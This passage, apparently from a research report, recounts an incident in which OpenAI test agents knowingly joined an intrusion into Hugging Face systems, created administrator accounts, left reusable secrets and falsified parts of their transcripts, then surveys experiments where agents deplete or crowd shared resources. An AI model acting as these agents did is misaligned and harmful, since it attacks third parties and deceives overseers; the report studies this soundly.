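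METR's explanation fits the timing better, because some agents kept going after they already had the answers, which a search for answers would not explain. But METR had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These readers made errors, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that the readers' summaries may have made the intruders' reasoning look better than it was.

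The test was faulty. According to OpenAI, 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR cites an estimate from the test's creators that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

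But the agents also put their task above a rule they knew. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their work and joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI's review suggests that training had encouraged this. Some models had earned rewards in training after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and such probing became more common over part of one training run.

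The models had also learned in training to work with other agents, and many treated messages on the board as assignments. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Others recruited agents that had nearly run out of budget and pressed them to try risky experiments for the group's benefit, and several of those agents crashed or broke their own runs. The agents developed rules to avoid disrupting each other's work on shared equipment, with labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. These rules sometimes failed, and they did not protect Hugging Face.

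About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Most or all of the others ran the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the safeguards in customers' versions.

### Detection and clean-up

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had identified whose agents were responsible. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

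On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The same day, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory with secrets that the earlier agents had left in the store. Cutting off the original agents would not have been enough, because other agents could find and use the secrets they had left behind.

On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.

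That same day, OpenAI blocked the test from running, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It announced its role on 21 July. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

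The attack might have been preventable. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May, eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response.

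### Harm that goes unreported

These cases can't show how often agents cause damage, because that would also require a count of the agents that caused none. The Hugging Face incident comes closest to having such a count. About 1,200 agents joined the message board out of at least tens of thousands, or at most around 6%. But many of those agents had impossible tasks, and all of them ran without the usual safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product. This is the company's own result from a single test, and it doesn't give a rate for agents in ordinary use.

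Overload often goes unnoticed until something breaks. Many of the 43 museums, libraries and archives surveyed did not realise that bot traffic was growing until it knocked their collections offline, according to the Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025). Wikimedia discovered how much of its resource-intensive traffic came from bots while it was moving its systems for other reasons. An institution whose site only slows down may never look for the cause.

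Even well-resourced investigators can miss things. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. Its six days of work used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. According to The Decoder's report on METR's proposals, a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A university library or a volunteer project could hardly afford an investigation on that scale.

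Publication also depends on organisations that may prefer to keep quiet. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other AI companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A firm whose document job starved its own chatbot has even less reason to tell anyone. None of the cases above involves an agent that replaced a shared credential without warning or opened extra accounts to get a larger quota. A replaced credential would usually look like an internal mistake, and the extra accounts would look to a provider like new customers, so neither is likely to become public even if it is common.

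## Do agents exhaust a shared resource when each works for its own user?

Records of real damage rarely show why an agent took too much. In an experiment, researchers set each agent's instructions and what it gains by taking more, so they can test whether a resource runs out even when every agent does its own job properly.

### A game with a shared stock

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a rate-limited API that many users' assistants share. Each assistant can use the API heavily for its own user or hold back to keep it available for everyone. The assistants don't know who the others are and can't talk to them. The team studied this conflict using three simple games, one of which is about a common pool, such as a forest where several loggers cut wood.

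In this game, *n* players share a stock *S* that starts at its maximum, *k*. In each round, every player chooses restraint or overuse, knowing only how many of the others showed restraint in the round before. A restrained player takes *S*/2*n*, and an overuser takes twice as much, *S*/*n*. If *c* players show restraint, the amount left is

*S*′ = *S* × *c*/2*n*

and the stock for the next round is

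min(*S*′ + 2*S*′(1 − *S*′/*k*), *k*).

If the stock is full and everyone shows restraint, they take half of it, and the other half grows back to the maximum.

Suppose four players share a maximum stock of 16 for 20 rounds. If all four show restraint, each takes 2 a round and ends with 40. If one player overuses in every round, it takes 4 in the first round while the others take 2 each, leaving 6. The remaining 6 grows by 2 × 6 × (1 − 6/16) = 7.5, so the second round starts with 13.5 instead of 16. The stock keeps falling towards about 7.1, more slowly each round. If all four overuse at once, each takes 4 in the first round and nothing is left to regrow.

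| Constant overusers | Each overuser earns | Each restrained player earns | Group total | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 160 | 95% |
| 1 | 46.1 | 23.1 | 115.4 | 65% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 37.4 | 14% |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 21.6 | 4% |
| 4 | 4 | – | 16 | 0% |

Willis and colleagues compare groups by welfare efficiency, which is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best. The best total here is 168, which the players get by showing restraint for 19 rounds and then taking everything in the last one.

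The first player to overuse the resource gains 6 and makes each of the others lose 17. A second player who joins in ends up with 12.5, but would have earned 23.1 by continuing to hold back. So a selfish player that looked far enough ahead would often hold back. But overuse earns twice as much in any single round, and the harm comes later and falls on everyone, so a player that looks only one round ahead will always overuse. Once the other three are all overusing, a player earns less by holding back (3.1) than by overusing (4).

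Regrowth can at most triple what is left after a round. If two of four players overuse the stock, only a quarter of it is left, so it shrinks every round until almost nothing remains. If one player does, three eighths is left, which is enough for the stock to survive at a lower level. In a group of any size, the stock survives only if fewer than a third of the players constantly overuse it.

Overuse is more tempting in a larger group. In a group of 64 with a stock 16 times as large, a lone overuser ends with about 79 instead of 40, while each of the other 63 players loses less than 1. Nobody has much reason to notice a loss that small, but the losses add up if many players overuse the stock.

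### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), the experiment that started this line of research with language models. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit. If each copy takes 10 tons a month, the lake stays full. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

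Two other versions use the same arithmetic with different stories. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to pollute a river. The researchers worded the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation. They ran each version five times per model, with each run lasting up to 12 simulated months.

The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The eight other models in the main comparison never did, and they usually exhausted the resource in the first month. An agent in such a group ended with about 20 units, but would have had 120 if everyone had shown restraint.

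Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these failures to poor foresight. In separate tests, they asked each model individually how much it would take. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and the models that did better on these tests also lasted longer in the simulation. This correlation fits their explanation, but it comes from a small set of models, and more capable models may simply do better at both.

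Discussion helped the stronger models. When the researchers removed it for the four models that had survived most often, overuse rose by 21% or 22% (the paper gives both figures). In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable level. But the first discussion came only after the first catch, which was too late for the weaker models.

The researchers also tried universalisation, an idea from moral philosophy in which a person judges an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units.

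This result is weaker evidence about moral reasoning than it seems. The sentence prompts the agent to think about everyone, but it also gives the answer to the calculation that most models were getting wrong. An agent could do well by treating the number as its limit and ignoring the rest. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to test the moral question without the number, or the number alone.

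Agreements among cooperative agents were also fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain per agent fell by almost half. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount at first, then cut back after the others objected.

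### Later versions of the fishery

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with eight of the original models and got the same successes and failures. Of the newer models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months and GPT-4o-mini lasted only one. With the universalisation sentence, GPT-4o-mini also lasted 12 months and collected the maximum of 120 tons per agent. Reaching that maximum requires the group to take exactly the sustainable amount every month, which suggests that the agents were following the number they had received. Two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, also received the number but still emptied the lake in the first month. The team ran each of these tests only three times.

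Groups that mix models are closer to real services, where different customers use different models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini survived every time. The GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month but kept to a limit after the others proposed one. With three DeepSeek-V3 and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year. When most of the agents were GPT-4o-mini, the lake was usually empty after a month. A cooperative majority wasn't always enough, though. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average.

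The scenario's framing also matters. Curvo and colleagues built a version, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, in which housemates must remove a growing pile of rubbish, each at a cost to itself. Of the 11 models they ran in both, 3 survived every fishery run and 8 survived every rubbish run. The agents often discussed taking turns in the rubbish scenario but never did so in the fishery. A model that fails in one scenario may therefore do well in another with the same incentives, so a single GovSim score can't establish how cooperative a model is in general.

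*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a more recent variant that gives agents a reason besides profit to fish. Each of five agents must obtain seven units of fish a round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings left drops out for good. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each. The agents could talk but, in the basic version, could not make binding rules.

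When the lake could sustainably provide 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, 72.5% of runs reached the twelfth round, but only 52.5% did so without losing an agent to starvation. The 72.5% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 53%, because Rehm used only a fishery and changed its rules.

Rehm then let the lake's capacity shrink during the run. In one version, the lake could provide exactly enough for all five agents over the 12 rounds, so they had to save some of the early surplus. Only 20% of runs reached the end, and only 5% did so without starvation. In a harsher version, fishing alone could not feed all five agents, and again 20% of runs reached the end. Part of the failure in the harsher version was unavoidable, but the agents could have avoided the result in the first. Newer models can manage a lake with plenty of fish, but most groups still failed when they had to plan for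 a shortage.

### Draining an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that, unlike those in GovSim, cannot discuss what to do or see what the others take. This makes the experiment more like a service with many unconnected customers. Four copies of one model each manage electricity for a user who has a surplus by day and a shortage at night. An agent can store its surplus, give some of it to a shared reserve, cut its user's flexible demand or draw on the reserve. If the reserve runs short, the public grid supplies the rest.

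The instructions tell each agent to keep its own user's supply going for as long as the run lasts. They warn that the reserve is limited and that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group. They don't tell the agent to preserve the reserve, to cooperate or to be selfish. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this.

The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts half full. Each round, it gains *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the amount in it, *K* is its capacity and *r* is the replenishment rate. It gains the most, *rK*/4, when half full and nothing when empty. If the agents neither cut demand nor give anything back, together they need 11 kWh from the reserve each round. The researchers held this demand constant and varied *r* so that the reserve's maximum gain per round was above, equal to or below 11 kWh.

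They measured depletion with the "reserve gap", the average shortfall below the half-full level as a share of that level. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never ended a round below half full, and 1 would mean that it was empty throughout. The half-full level adjusts for the capacity that the reserve loses as heavy use wears it out. Each figure in the table is the mean of ten runs.

| Fastest replenishment, kWh a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
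|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The agents left the reserve alone when they could meet their needs without draining it. Once demand exceeded what the reserve could replace, all three models drew it down. In the scarcest of these conditions, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. The decline speeds up because a reserve below half full replenishes more slowly while the users' needs stay the same. The gaps were even larger when the team raised both the replenishment rate and the demand, so slow replenishment wasn't the cause.

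The agents needed to make only a small cut to save the reserve. In the scarcest condition, they had to reduce their combined use by about 1.8 kWh a round, or roughly 0.5 kWh each from a nightly demand of 10 kWh. This estimate ignores storage losses and wear on the reserve. To check that sustainable use was possible, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a single planner would do for all four users. The planner kept the reserve at least half full in every condition.

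They also calculated what self-interested players would do, which depends on how much the players care about the future. If each round counts 95% as much as the one before it, service ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as service now, and the players preserve the reserve even though each considers only its own supply. At 90%, service ten rounds away counts about 35% as much, and the players drain the reserve about as far as the language models did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient players, and self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion.

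This comparison doesn't show why the agents behaved as they did. The team notes that poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Raising the reasoning effort didn't reliably fix the problem. Gemini's gap in the scarcest condition fell from 0.46 to 0.10, but GPT's and Grok's gaps did not improve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the depletion self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve later had to do without it. But the loss over 24 rounds was modest. Electricity from the grid came to between 17 and 40 kWh per run, or 2–4% of the users' total demand at night. Saving the reserve by cutting demand by 1.8 kWh in every round would have meant a total cut of about 44 kWh, and the paper's calculations treat a kWh of reduced demand as half as bad as one from the grid. By that measure, GPT's groups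 may have lost no more by draining the reserve than they would have by saving it. The main reason to save it is what happens after round 24, since an empty reserve can recover only if someone puts energy into it.

### Hundreds of programs

In GovSim and the energy experiment, models make decisions in every round, which takes a lot of computing when there are many players. Willis and colleagues instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then write it as a short program. The programs play the game, so hundreds can take part with little computing. They can respond to what others did earlier, but they aren't agents in this report's sense, because no language model runs while they play.

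The researchers had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies for the three games. For half of the strategies, the request included a word such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and for the other half, a word such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". The paper calls these strategies Collective and Selfish. Each model wrote 512 of each kind for each game, and the researchers then mixed them in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

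In the common-pool game, groups made up only of Claude's or GPT's collective strategies did well at every size. For both models, welfare fell as the share of selfish strategies grew, and in mostly selfish groups it fell further the larger the group was. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four with any mixture, even an entirely selfish one, but in groups of 64 they reached a welfare efficiency of only 50% even when every strategy was collective.

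A strategy's label is therefore a poor guide to what the program does, and a user who asks for an assistant that considers the group may not get one. Across every possible history of a short four-player game, Gemini's collective programs chose restraint 33% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT's. In the common-pool game, using the word "collective" itself led all three models to produce programs that were closer to the selfish set than to the other collective ones.

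The other two games have no stock that can run out. In the public goods game, each player can keep its money or put it into a fund that doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the players contribute. Mostly selfish groups also did badly in both games for some or all of the models. In the public goods game, mostly selfish groups of GPT's strategies came close to the worst result, in which nobody ever contributes.

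These tests fix the share of selfish strategies in advance. To find out what share would develop if users could switch, the team also simulated 512 users who each start with one model and one attitude. In every generation, each user's program plays several games in randomly chosen groups. The user then compares results with one other random user and copies that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the difference between their results on a scale from 0 to 1.

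This is a weak form of imitation. A user copies someone with an equal result half the time, and copies someone with the greatest possible advantage only 73% of the time. But small advantages add up over the simulation's 2,000 generations. The averages over the last 100 generations were as follows:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 |
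|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games and almost everyone did badly. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only collective users. This almost never happens in a group of 64, where each selfish member can also take more with barely noticeable effect on the others.

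Selfish users weren't always harmful. In the common-pool game with groups of four, 41% of users ended up with selfish strategies from Gemini, yet welfare was still at 91%. The results depend on how strongly users imitate success, although large groups did worse than small ones at every strength the team tried. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, and it assumes users can see how well others are doing. The team presents its results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast.

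### How far this applies to real services

The biggest difference between these games and an API is that overuse can't permanently deplete most APIs. A token bucket refills at the same rate regardless of past use, so the full allowance returns once users slow down. In the common-pool game, if everyone overuses the resource in one round, nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

Past use does have lasting effects on some shared resources. One is a monthly budget, which restraint can make last longer but, unlike the fish in a lake, can't make regrow. The servers in Huang and Liu's experiment stayed slow long after a burst of extra sessions had ended. A website's owner can also lose patience, as SourceHut did when it blocked whole cloud providers.

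GovSim also lacks the individual limits that many commercial services impose on their customers. Any agent may ask for all the fish in the lake. If each of the five could take no more than 10 tons a month, a full lake would refill every month, however much they asked for. The experiments therefore apply best to resources where nobody enforces an individual limit, such as many public websites, or where users can get around it by opening more accounts.

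Who runs the agents also matters. A firm whose own agents compete for one account can assign each a share. The anonymous players in Willis and colleagues' games are closer to agents in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, such as the public internet, where no central authority can assign shares. Agents there often cannot discuss limits either, so cooperation may be harder than it looks in GovSim, where agents can talk to each other.

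Few users would tell an assistant to be selfish, so the selfish half of the strategies is somewhat artificial. But in the energy experiment, a private goal was enough to make agents act selfishly, even with a warning about the effect on the group. An ordinary request to finish a job as quickly as possible also gives an agent a private goal, often without any warning. Developers could train models to consider other users or tell them to do so in their standard instructions, and Willis and colleagues list both as ideas for future tests.

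The choice of models is another reason for caution. Willis and colleagues used small, cheap versions of three models, though they describe them as state of the art, and ran them at low reasoning effort to save money. The larger models in GovSim did much better than the small ones, so results from small models may exaggerate the danger. But extra reasoning helped only one of the three models in the energy experiment, and it can lead to solutions that few users would want. When Rehm let agents vote on binding rules in the harshest version of his fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of runs that ended without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but in all 11 successful runs the group had removed some of its members.

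## Why do agents crowd one service and leave another idle?

In the fishery and energy experiments, an agent that took too much benefited, at least for a while. But agents can also overload one service while another is idle, even when they gain nothing from crowding. If they run on the same model and see the same information, they tend to make the same choice at the same time.

Economists call a version of this the El Farol problem, which W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994. In it, people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because they all go when they expect a quiet night and all stay home when they expect a crowd.

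### Sixteen jobs and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. When both servers were working, A could process six jobs a round and B two. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted, and the rejected agents could try again. Jobs expired after four rounds.

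Each agent had instructions to finish its own job in time. All the agents saw the same status report, which gave each server's capacity from two rounds earlier. In some runs they also saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round.

A well-organised group could keep both servers busy and finish in two rounds, at eight jobs a round. Groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna took four rounds when they could see the request counts. All 16 agents first chose A, which processed six jobs while B stood idle. The ten rejected agents then all moved to B, which processed two jobs while A stood idle. The remaining eight all returned to A, which processed six more, and the last two jobs finished in the fourth round. All 12 groups followed this sequence.

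Jobs waited an average of 1.25 rounds, compared with 0.5 if both servers had been busy from the start. If every agent had kept trying only A, the average wait would have been about 0.88 rounds, so the groups did worse with two servers than they could have done with one. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly retried A, and the average wait fell to 0.83 rounds.

Each agent's move to B was reasonable, since A had just turned away ten requests and B had received none. B was the better choice for any agent that moved alone. The problem was that all the requests went to the same service. It wasn't a retry storm, because no agent sent more than one request a round.

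### Capacity that nobody tries

In the main experiment, A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered. The status report still listed A's capacity as zero, so its six places would go unused unless an agent tried it anyway.

In one test, 12 agents had tried only service B, and service A had just recovered. When they weren't told that A might recover, Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose it in 1,152 combined decisions. Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that A could recover and would stay available if it did. With this explanation and a detailed status report, Luna chose A 58% of the time and Haiku chose it 99% of the time. When the report was shorter but had the same capacity figures, only about 1% of choices went to A.

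The request counts that had kept Luna's agents synchronized were useful here. In one version of the experiment without the added explanation, Haiku's groups missed 74% of their deadlines with the counts hidden and 20% with them visible. When the counts were visible, one agent's successful request to A was enough to show the other agents that A was working again. An operator who hid the counts to prevent crowding could therefore leave a recovered server idle for longer.

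### Six jobs or eight

To study crowding separately from discovery, the researchers set up the final round themselves. Seven jobs were done and nine remained, with one round to go. A could process six jobs and B two, and every agent saw a record of a successful request to A in the previous round. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

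| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

At least one job has to fail whatever the agents do. In all 24 Haiku groups that were given the explanation of A's recovery, all nine agents chose A, so three jobs failed. Even a selfish agent would have done better to choose B, because with the other eight at A, it was certain to succeed at B but had only a 67% chance at A.

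The nine agents received identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so their choices could differ only through randomness in the model's output. If each agent independently chooses A with the same probability *p*, the group completes, on average, at most 7.40 jobs, a little short of eight. This maximum occurs when *p* is about 0.74. At *p* = 1, the group completes six. With the shorter status report, Luna sent 74% of its requests to A and completed 7.33 jobs on average. With the detailed report, it sent 98% to A and completed 6.17.

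In a later comparison of five models, all given the detailed report, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed an average of 6.00 to 6.04 jobs. Sol and Opus crowded A even though they were set to a medium level of reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead overused B, the smaller server, sending it about two thirds of its requests, and completed 4.88 jobs. In a separate test, Haiku still chose A every time when the agents were told that nine of them remained.

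Publishing the successful request had mixed results. It raised Sol's average from 2.12 jobs to 6.00, because without it nearly all of Sol's agents queued for B. Luna and Haiku were already sending about half their requests to A, and their averages changed by only a quarter of a job, down for Luna and up for Haiku. When A recovered to a capacity of only three, Luna's agents acted on the published record, which was correct, and this lowered their average from 4.71 jobs to 3.75 out of a possible five.

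Crowding did no harm when there was enough capacity or time. A could process all the jobs when six were left instead of nine, and the three agents it had rejected could finish if there was an extra round. An operator therefore can't tell from unanimous choices alone that something is wrong. They have to compare the demand on a server with what it can process before the jobs expire.

### Different numbers for different agents

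If identical inputs cause the crowding, giving each agent a different input should reduce it. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without telling the agents how to use it. Either all nine agents in a group received the same number, or each received a different one. Each figure below is the average number of jobs completed in the final round across 24 groups.

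| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The researchers used the same 24 numbers in both arrangements and changed only which agents were grouped together. Sol sent almost the same share of its requests to A in both, 160 of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. The gain came entirely from how those choices were distributed within the groups.

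Sol apparently based its choice on the number. In another test it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Among nine agents with different numbers, two or three will usually have a high one, which is about how many should go to B. When agents share a number, they tend to make the same choice. In 17 of Sol's 24 groups with a shared number, every agent chose A. In the other seven, most agents chose B, and each group completed only two to four jobs.

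Haiku ignored the numbers, and Luna's small gain was not statistically significant. This test did not include Opus. In the five-model comparison, Opus refused to answer 72 of 216 prompts that contained a number, and its groups completed 5.71 jobs on average.

Haiku did spread its requests when the researchers told it to choose B if its number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because some groups have more agents with low numbers than others. Reaching eight every time requires something to assign the jobs, as the schedulers in a later section do.

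In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in a task, with a target of one third taking part. When the four shared an identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Private random identifiers made the choices nearly independent, but other identifiers that look different may not differ enough to do this.

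The researchers then gave each agent its own identifier in a common format that starts with the creation time. All four identifiers in a group were created in the same millisecond, so they started with the same digits. A third of the agents should have taken part, but 95% of Sol's and 93% of Gemini's did. Both models behaved as if they read the identifier as a fraction and took part when it was below one third. Read that way, every identifier created at the time of the experiment comes to about 1/157. Databases and service APIs use identifiers like these, so agents that start together could make the same choice even though each has its own identifier.

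Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently didn't fully solve this. When they shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

### Warning agents about the crowd

An operator might instead publish a warning that others are likely to follow the same advice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of the *N* drivers choose a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip.

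With no traffic report, nearly all the agents changed roads every day in response to their own last trip, and the average trip took 96 minutes. When a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents split almost evenly between the roads and the average fell to 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

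The agents apparently expected the others to follow the advice, so they avoided the recommended road. Because they all reasoned the same way, it stayed nearly empty. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could cut that to 26.4 by switching if no one else switched. The agents rarely switched, even after 100 days. Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less willing to follow the advice after the warning, but they did not settle on one road.

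The warning worked better when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 agents, where those not warned saw the previous day's travel times, warning five lowered the average travel time from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. All-human groups stayed close to an even split between the roads with or without the warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

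The server, identifier and road experiments all come from one team and use simple simulated choices. The exact rates are also unstable. In one version of the server test, the share of Luna's agents that chose A without the success record ranged from 27% to 52% across test dates with the same prompt.

### More sophisticated populations

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied how the effect of agents' sophistication depends on how scarce a resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve *C* of them at once, and they overload it if more than *C* try. An agent scores a point for using the resource when there is room or for holding back when there isn't, and loses a point otherwise.

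Each agent's language model reads a list of recent demand figures, such as "3, 1, 2, 4", and predicts the next number. A separate program turns the prediction into a probability *q* that demand will fit within capacity. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *p* is its tendency to follow the forecast. If *q* is 0.8, an agent with *p* = 1 tries to use the resource 80% of the time, and one with *p* = 0 tries 20% of the time.

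Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, each agent makes an independent random choice with probability *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. The others add different models, learning from rewards, or both, and the most sophisticated also lets agents group with others of similar tendencies.

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population overloaded the resource least. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while agents choosing independently at random would have done so in about 26%. When capacity was well above half the number of agents, the two most sophisticated populations caused almost no overload.

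The group sizes explain much of this. The most sophisticated population usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Three agents acting together overload a resource with room for two, but not one with room for four. More sophisticated populations didn't always cause more overload, though. Under scarcity, the second-simplest population did worst. Its seven identical models learned from rewards and could all end up moving together.

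The models had only 124 to 410 million parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Johnson argues that models of this size suit small devices without a reliable internet connection, but these models only predicted digits, and a program made the final choice at random. The simplest population also had an advantage, because Johnson set its probability using the true capacity and the number of agents, which a real agent would have to find out. The program used the true capacity for the other populations too, but only to interpret their forecasts.

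Agents can also leave capacity idle. When capacity was plentiful, demand from the most sophisticated population stayed at around three or four users, so with room for six, a third to a half of the capacity went unused. Independent random choices would have averaged six users but caused overload in about 34% of rounds. Which population is better depends on whether overload or idle capacity does more harm.

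Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with larger commercial models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With four agents and room for two, groups of these models caused overload in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models and 31.25% for coin flips. The runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added, so model size may not explain the gap.

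Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the agents held back most of the time, often because their prompts told them to be cautious or pessimistic. The longest stretch each of these agents went without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them never obtained it in 100 rounds. An operator who monitors only for overload would miss these agents, because an agent that never gets served looks much like one with no work to do.

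## Do agents keep to a limit that nothing enforces?

Suppose an office tells its agents to make no more than 100 searches a day, but the search service accepts 10,000. The service enforces its limit, because its software refuses the 10,001st search. The office has merely stated its limit, which holds only if each agent counts its searches and stops at 100.

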